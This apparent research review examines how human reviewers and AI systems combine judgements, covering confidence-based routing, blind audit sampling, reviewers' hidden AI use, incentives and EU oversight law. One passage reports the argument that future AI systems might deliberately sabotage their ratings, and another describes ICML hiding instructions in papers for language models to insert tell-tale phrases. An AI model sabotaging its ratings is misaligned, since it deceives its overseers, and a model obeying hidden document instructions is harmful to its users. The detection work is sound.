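
In September 2024, the researchers tested these predictions on 2,000 new people. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. Under two policies, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest.

| Who decided | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
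| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only that 57% of such statements were true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | Only that 65% of all statements were true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Under the best policy, people improved on this by 1.6 percentage points, but only because they didn't decide the cases where the AI was confident. When they decided every case, they were less accurate than the AI alone, even if they saw its probability.

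Hiding the AI's probability lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points when people decided every case. When they decided only the uncertain cases, hiding it changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A team could therefore get independent judgements on uncertain cases while losing almost no accuracy, at least in this task.

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about also saved time. People spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement under the best policy, counting the statements nobody had to judge, compared with 45 seconds when they judged every statement with the AI's probability.

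The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which was not quite true. People who saw nothing specific from the AI did better than predicted, probably because a weak common cause made the statements on which the AI was confident somewhat easier for people too.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

Participants didn't follow the AI when it was confident, perhaps because they undervalued its information or overvalued their own. They were certainly too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. They made these mistakes even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

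To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined their own information with the AI's probability, and compared this with the statistically best method. Correcting people's overconfidence would have achieved 1.7 points of the possible 2.2-point gain in accuracy, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. The analysis assumes that everyone combined information in the same way, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

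Radiologists seem to have the opposite problem. Moehring told Krass in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) that an earlier experiment with more than 225 radiologists found that they judged their own information fairly accurately but gave the AI too little weight. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but seeing its assessment did not improve their average accuracy. They also treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate from their own, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, a hospital might need to show radiologists the AI's record, while a platform using amateur fact-checkers might need to show the fact-checkers their own records.

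People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. In the second stage, people who saw the AI's probability for every statement were less likely to search the web than those who did not. The reduced effort did little measurable harm on average. The largest effect was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 points.

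### Replacing the AI with a better one

Because V(x) describes people, not the AI, the researchers could estimate what would happen with a different model. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, web access and had it assign probabilities to 5,000 statements.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
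| AI decides if confident, otherwise people see its probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but the gain over the AI alone shrinks from more than 2 points to less than half a point. Most of those statements are near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are barely better than the AI. Letting people decide every statement would lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

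Even the small remaining gain may be an overestimate. There were no new participants, so the estimate assumes that people would do as well on the statements GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. A statement that a capable model is still uncertain about after searching the web is probably harder for a person with a search engine too.

The odds condition leads to a similar conclusion for the confirmation tree. People who saw nothing specific from the AI were right 68.9% of the time. If all errors were independent, two of them could improve on an AI that was right up to about 83% of the time. GPT-4o was below that limit, and a tree would have reached about 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol is above it, and a tree would lower its accuracy from 86.4% to about 84.5%. Both results would be worse if the errors had common causes.

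### Why withholding the verdict helped in other experiments

These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose fact-checkers did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict, but hiding the verdict took away less help in that experiment. The DeepMind AI had searched the web, so people could still use the sources it had found. GPT-4o gave no sources, so people who could not see its probability got no help from it.

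The form of the advice also differed. A probability of 55% gives a person little reason to stop checking, whereas the DeepMind participants who over-relied most had read a written argument for a definite conclusion. Unlike an argument, a calibrated probability is closer to 50% when the AI is more likely to be wrong.

The two teams also made different comparisons. The 3.5-point benefit of showing GPT-4o's probability came from people who judged every statement, including those where the AI was confident and usually right. The DeepMind result covers only uncertain sentences. On uncertain statements, Agarwal and colleagues found almost no difference between showing the probability and hiding it, so the experiments conflict much less than they appear to.

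The confirmation tree's success in ten datasets is also compatible with these results, because the tree was compared with people who received AI advice. A procedure can be more accurate than advised people and still be less accurate than the AI alone.

### Errors that the average hides

The strongest argument for independent review is that average accuracy is often the wrong goal, because it counts every error equally.

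Suppose an AI reports that a patient is clear, and two people who have not seen its answer both suspect cancer. Let m now be the share of the AI's "clear" reports that are right, and let a missed cancer be k times as harmful as a needless scan. If the people are equally accurate on patients with and without cancer, and all errors are independent, a scan is worthwhile when

m/(1−m) < k × (p/(1−p))²

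With people who are 70% accurate and k = 1, the limit is again 84.5%. With k = 10, it rises to 98.2%. Independent reviewers can therefore be worth having even when the AI is much more accurate than they are, if the errors they catch are serious enough. By the same reasoning, the team should be slower to overrule the AI when it reports cancer and both people see none.

To be as cautious as possible, a team can have the AI flag every patient. Berger and colleagues point out that the tree then clears a patient only if both people do. Agarwal and colleagues' method can also account for one kind of error doing more harm than the other, if V(x) measures the harm avoided instead of the share of right answers, but they weight both kinds equally in their published results.

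Systematic errors are a different problem, because routing by confidence fails when the confidence is misplaced. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o because they had labels for about 42,000 statements. If a new kind of case appears, the AI may be confidently wrong about all of it, and no person will review those cases. Jain and colleagues add that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage their ratings, and that people may remain harder to fool than AI raters in some ways. They also argue that people will have to be consulted about human preferences, because people are right about those by definition. None of these reasons for human review requires people to be more accurate than the AI on average, but the first two require reviewers whose judgement the AI has not influenced.

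### Blind random samples

A team can let the AI decide most cases and still check it independently by having people judge a random sample without seeing its answers. The team uses the sample to estimate the AI's error rate, so the reviewers' mistakes do not make decisions on the other cases less accurate.

Suppose reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen cases and find no AI errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of this would be (1−e)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

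e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

This assumes the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share c, the chance of finding none becomes (1−ce)³⁰⁰ and the limit becomes 0.99%/c.

| Share of AI errors that reviewers catch | Upper limit after finding none in 300 cases | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
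|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 370 |
| 44% | 2.3% | 680 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,500 |

The 44% comes from the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3 between the reviewer's errors and the AI's. The 20% is roughly how often the inexperienced radiologists chose the right mammogram category after seeing a wrong suggestion. If reviewers in an audit see the AI's answers and are influenced as strongly, the AI's error rate could still be 5% even if they find no errors in 300 cases. Even blind reviewers share some of the AI's errors, so the team still needs to estimate c, which it can do by including cases that the AI is known to have got wrong.

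Reviewers will also dispute some right answers. If they wrongly dispute a share f of these, the share of cases they dispute is d = ce + f(1−e), and the AI's error rate is

e = (d − f)/(c − f)

Suppose reviewers dispute 18 of the 300 cases, or 6%, and catch 80% of the AI's errors. The AI's error rate is then about 2.6% if f is 4%, about 1.3% if f is 5%, and zero if f is 6%. A small uncertainty in f therefore makes the estimate of the AI's error rate very uncertain, and chance variation in the number of disputes adds more uncertainty.

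It is safer to investigate each dispute. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 20 randomly chosen statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database. The database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, and the other 8 were real errors by the model. If those 20 are typical, the model's real errors on disputed statements make up about 5% of all statements, rather than the 13.6% implied by its score. But investigating only the disputes can never raise the estimated error rate, because it leaves out every case where the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake.

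A random sample can also miss a rare but serious failure. If the AI is always wrong about a kind of case that makes up one in 1,000 cases, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. A team that knows which cases would be most dangerous to get wrong can sample them separately. Finding no errors in 300 of those cases would give the same 1% limit for that group, again only if the reviewers catch every error.

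## Keeping reviews independent in everyday work

A blind audit sample is only useful if the reviewers are really blind. This is harder to ensure at work than in an experiment, where researchers control what people see and usually have their attention for less than an hour. Reviewers at work have a queue to clear, phones in their pockets and colleagues who talk to them.

### First answers that mean nothing

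Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reviewers enter an arbitrary first answer just to see the AI's, but two experiments give some idea.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with five possible answers each. One group could ask ChatGPT from the start. Another group could first answer alone or skip that step, and then saw the same puzzle with ChatGPT available. This second group's first answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 33% in a group with no AI and 20% expected from random clicking. Most people therefore seem to have tried to answer the puzzles themselves.

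People who tried the puzzle first gave the right final answer 67% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had ChatGPT from the start. Those who tried first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions. The experiment shows that a first attempt can lead people to seek more help, but it doesn't show that a first attempt protects them from ChatGPT's errors, because ChatGPT's answers were always right.

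Locking an AI tool for a set time is a poor substitute for requiring people to write a first answer. In *Who Thinks First?*, an essay-writing experiment by Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), participants could talk to a tutoring chatbot throughout, but an ordinary chatbot that would write text for them was locked at first. For one group, it unlocked when a classifier found a position and a supporting argument in the draft, which 98 of 107 people achieved. For another, it unlocked after the time someone in the first group had taken to unlock it. Of the 60 people in the timed group whose chatbot unlocked before they submitted, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing. Some may have been reading or thinking.

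A team could likewise require a reason with the first answer. Token answers would then take more work, but a classifier can only check whether the reviewer gave a reason, not whether they believe it. In the essay experiment, the two groups were about equally good at spotting flawed passages afterwards.

Accuracy is a better test. If first answers are clearly less accurate than those given when no AI answer will follow, as in the kidney trial, reviewers are probably not putting much effort into them.

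### Private use of another AI

A reviewer who can't see the AI's answer may ask a chatbot. The best estimates of how often this happens come from studies of paid online work, in which researchers look for AI-written text.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They logged copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. These signs suggested that 8% of participants on Prolific had used a language model, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect the platform as much as AI use, because 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts.

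Other estimates fall in between. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate of 33% to 46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk, and a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using AI. These figures include people who only polished their own wording, which does little harm to independence. But a reviewer who clicks "true" or "false" has no text to paste, so any AI use would leave less trace.

The damage depends on how many answers people copy. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, a blind reviewer caught 44% of the AI's errors. If 8% of the reviewer's answers came from an AI that makes the same mistakes, the reviewer would catch about 40%. The reviewer would catch 29% if 34% of the answers were copied, and 7% if 84% were. A different model would catch some of the errors, though models tend to make the same ones.

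Some professional reviewers also use language models against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a check at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, on peer reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers hid an instruction in each submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include in the review two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 506 reviewers who had broken the agreement, in 795 reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

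Those 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI, so the rate was higher among those who had promised not to use it. The trick would also have missed anyone who reworded the output or found the hidden text, and the method was public for most of the review period.

Researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers have no reliable defence against AI-written ones. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 155, 100 had run such studies and 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Among those 44, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were slower than their other participants, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the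 difference could be due to chance.

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk probably reduced AI use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

### What the queue gives away

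Suppose an AI flags 100 claims as false and a team sends only those to a reviewer, with the AI's verdicts hidden. A reviewer who knows how the queue works can still infer every verdict. If the team mixes in 25 claims that the AI did not flag, a reviewer who assumes that every claim was flagged is still right 80% of the time. Mixing in 100 instead lowers this to 50% but doubles the work. Reviewing the extra claims can also reveal false claims that the AI missed.

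A queue sorted by the AI's score reveals even more about the AI's answers. The best evidence that order matters is still the experiment with fingerprint examiners, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for reviewers of AI output. Shuffling the queue needs no extra staff, but urgent cases may wait longer. Sending reviewers only the cases the AI was unsure about is less of a problem, because they learn that a case is hard but not which answer the AI preferred.

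### Volume and time pressure

People tend to skim long AI output. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of software engineers working with coding agents, participants mostly thought about the case in which everything works and rarely analysed or evaluated what the agent had done.

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested time pressure with 485 people who solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be wrong on some puzzles. Without the chatbot, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%, partly because running out of time counted as an error. But those who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). The pathologists described earlier did give the AI's estimate more weight under a countdown, so the evidence is mixed.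 Neither experiment tested fatigue, which builds up over a shift.

Field data on review times and override rates would help, but little seems to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. An override rate is also hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers overrule 2% of an AI's answers and are always right to do so, the AI may be wrong 2% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or 10% of the time, with reviewers missing four errors out of five.

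### Paying people to be right

A reviewer who is unsure can often say so and pass the case on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that AI advice almost stops people from doing this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

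The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. In experiment 2, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

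Having money at stake made people with AI more accurate, and when they could choose whether to get its advice, they asked for it less often. But they still declined to answer far less often than they should have. With these payments, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 4, people with AI and money at stake were right 14% of the time and wrong about 79%, so they lost 6.5 cents per question on average, while those without AI lost less than a cent.

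Marcoccia and colleagues tested an AI that was almost always wrong, which is an extreme case, and did not test a reliable one. With a good AI, it would be sensible for people to answer more questions. The result is still a warning for teams that rely on reviewers to refer doubtful cases to a colleague, because seeing the AI's answer may remove the doubt. Asking reviewers "are you sure enough to decide?" before showing them that answer would avoid this, though the researchers did not test it.

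In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Another 212 people got neither these rewards nor the feedback.

| Outcome | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI's wrong answer, after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the AI's right answer, after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
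| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

People overrode wrong answers twice as often without rejecting more right ones, which few of the procedures in earlier sections achieved. However, accuracy without the chatbot rose even more than accuracy with a wrong AI, widening the gap from 12 points to 19. People may therefore have become better at the puzzles generally rather than especially resistant to the AI. The figures without the chatbot come from only one puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, so either could account for most of the improvement.

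Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first, Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. The three experiments did not test this advice.

### What European law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output. Awareness may not help much, since people in the Google DeepMind experiment over-relied on the AI's verdict despite a warning.

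Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields could do some of the worst harm.

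The rule's word "separately" does not require blind verification. The explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows one of the two verifiers to be the person operating the system, and says that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Both verifiers may see the system's match first, and the second may know what the first concluded. The failed verification in the Mayfield case might therefore satisfy a rule worded like this.

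Article 14 doesn't require anyone to judge before seeing the AI's answer. An organisation that wants this has to write its own rule, as the Dutch police did for fingerprints. The stricter version of ICML's *LLM Policy* goes further and bans language models from every stage of reviewing.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

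Regulators will then have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can show that a system displays a warning about automation bias, but not whether its reviewers catch errors.

### Locks, logs and planted errors

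The simplest control is software that locks the reviewer's first answer. It saves that answer with a time stamp, only then shows the AI's answer, and keeps the original if the reviewer changes their mind. This stops reviewers from looking at the AI's answer early or rewriting their first answer later, but they can still enter a token answer or ask another AI. The evidence for locking is the same mixed evidence as for judging first.

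Once the team knows the correct answers, it can use a log of revisions to count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. The veterinary radiologists' log showed that they hardly ever changed anything. There is little evidence that keeping a log improves judgement by itself, but it lets a manager see whether the second look has any effect.

Planted errors are the most informative control. The team inserts AI answers it knows are wrong, counts how many each reviewer catches, and removes them before anyone acts on them. The team can also give reviewers immediate feedback on these cases, whereas in ordinary review nobody knows the right answer straight away. Shaw and Nave came closest to testing this approach. They planted wrong answers and gave participants feedback, but their experiment used puzzles and lasted one session.

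A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range is still 50% to 70%, so a small team may have to pool its reviewers' results. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

Planting errors also changes how often reviewers see them. If an AI is wrong on 10 of 1,000 cases and the team adds 50 cases with planted errors, reviewers meet an error about once in 18 cases instead of once in 100. They may look harder as a result, which is good, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the planting continues. They may also start to reject more right answers, so the team should count those rejections too.

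Planted cases could even reveal that a reviewer is privately using AI, if the team picks questions that popular models get wrong in a recognisable way. A blind reviewer who keeps giving the models' wrong answers has probably been using one. Such questions are hard to find and soon go out of date. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three more advanced models, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.
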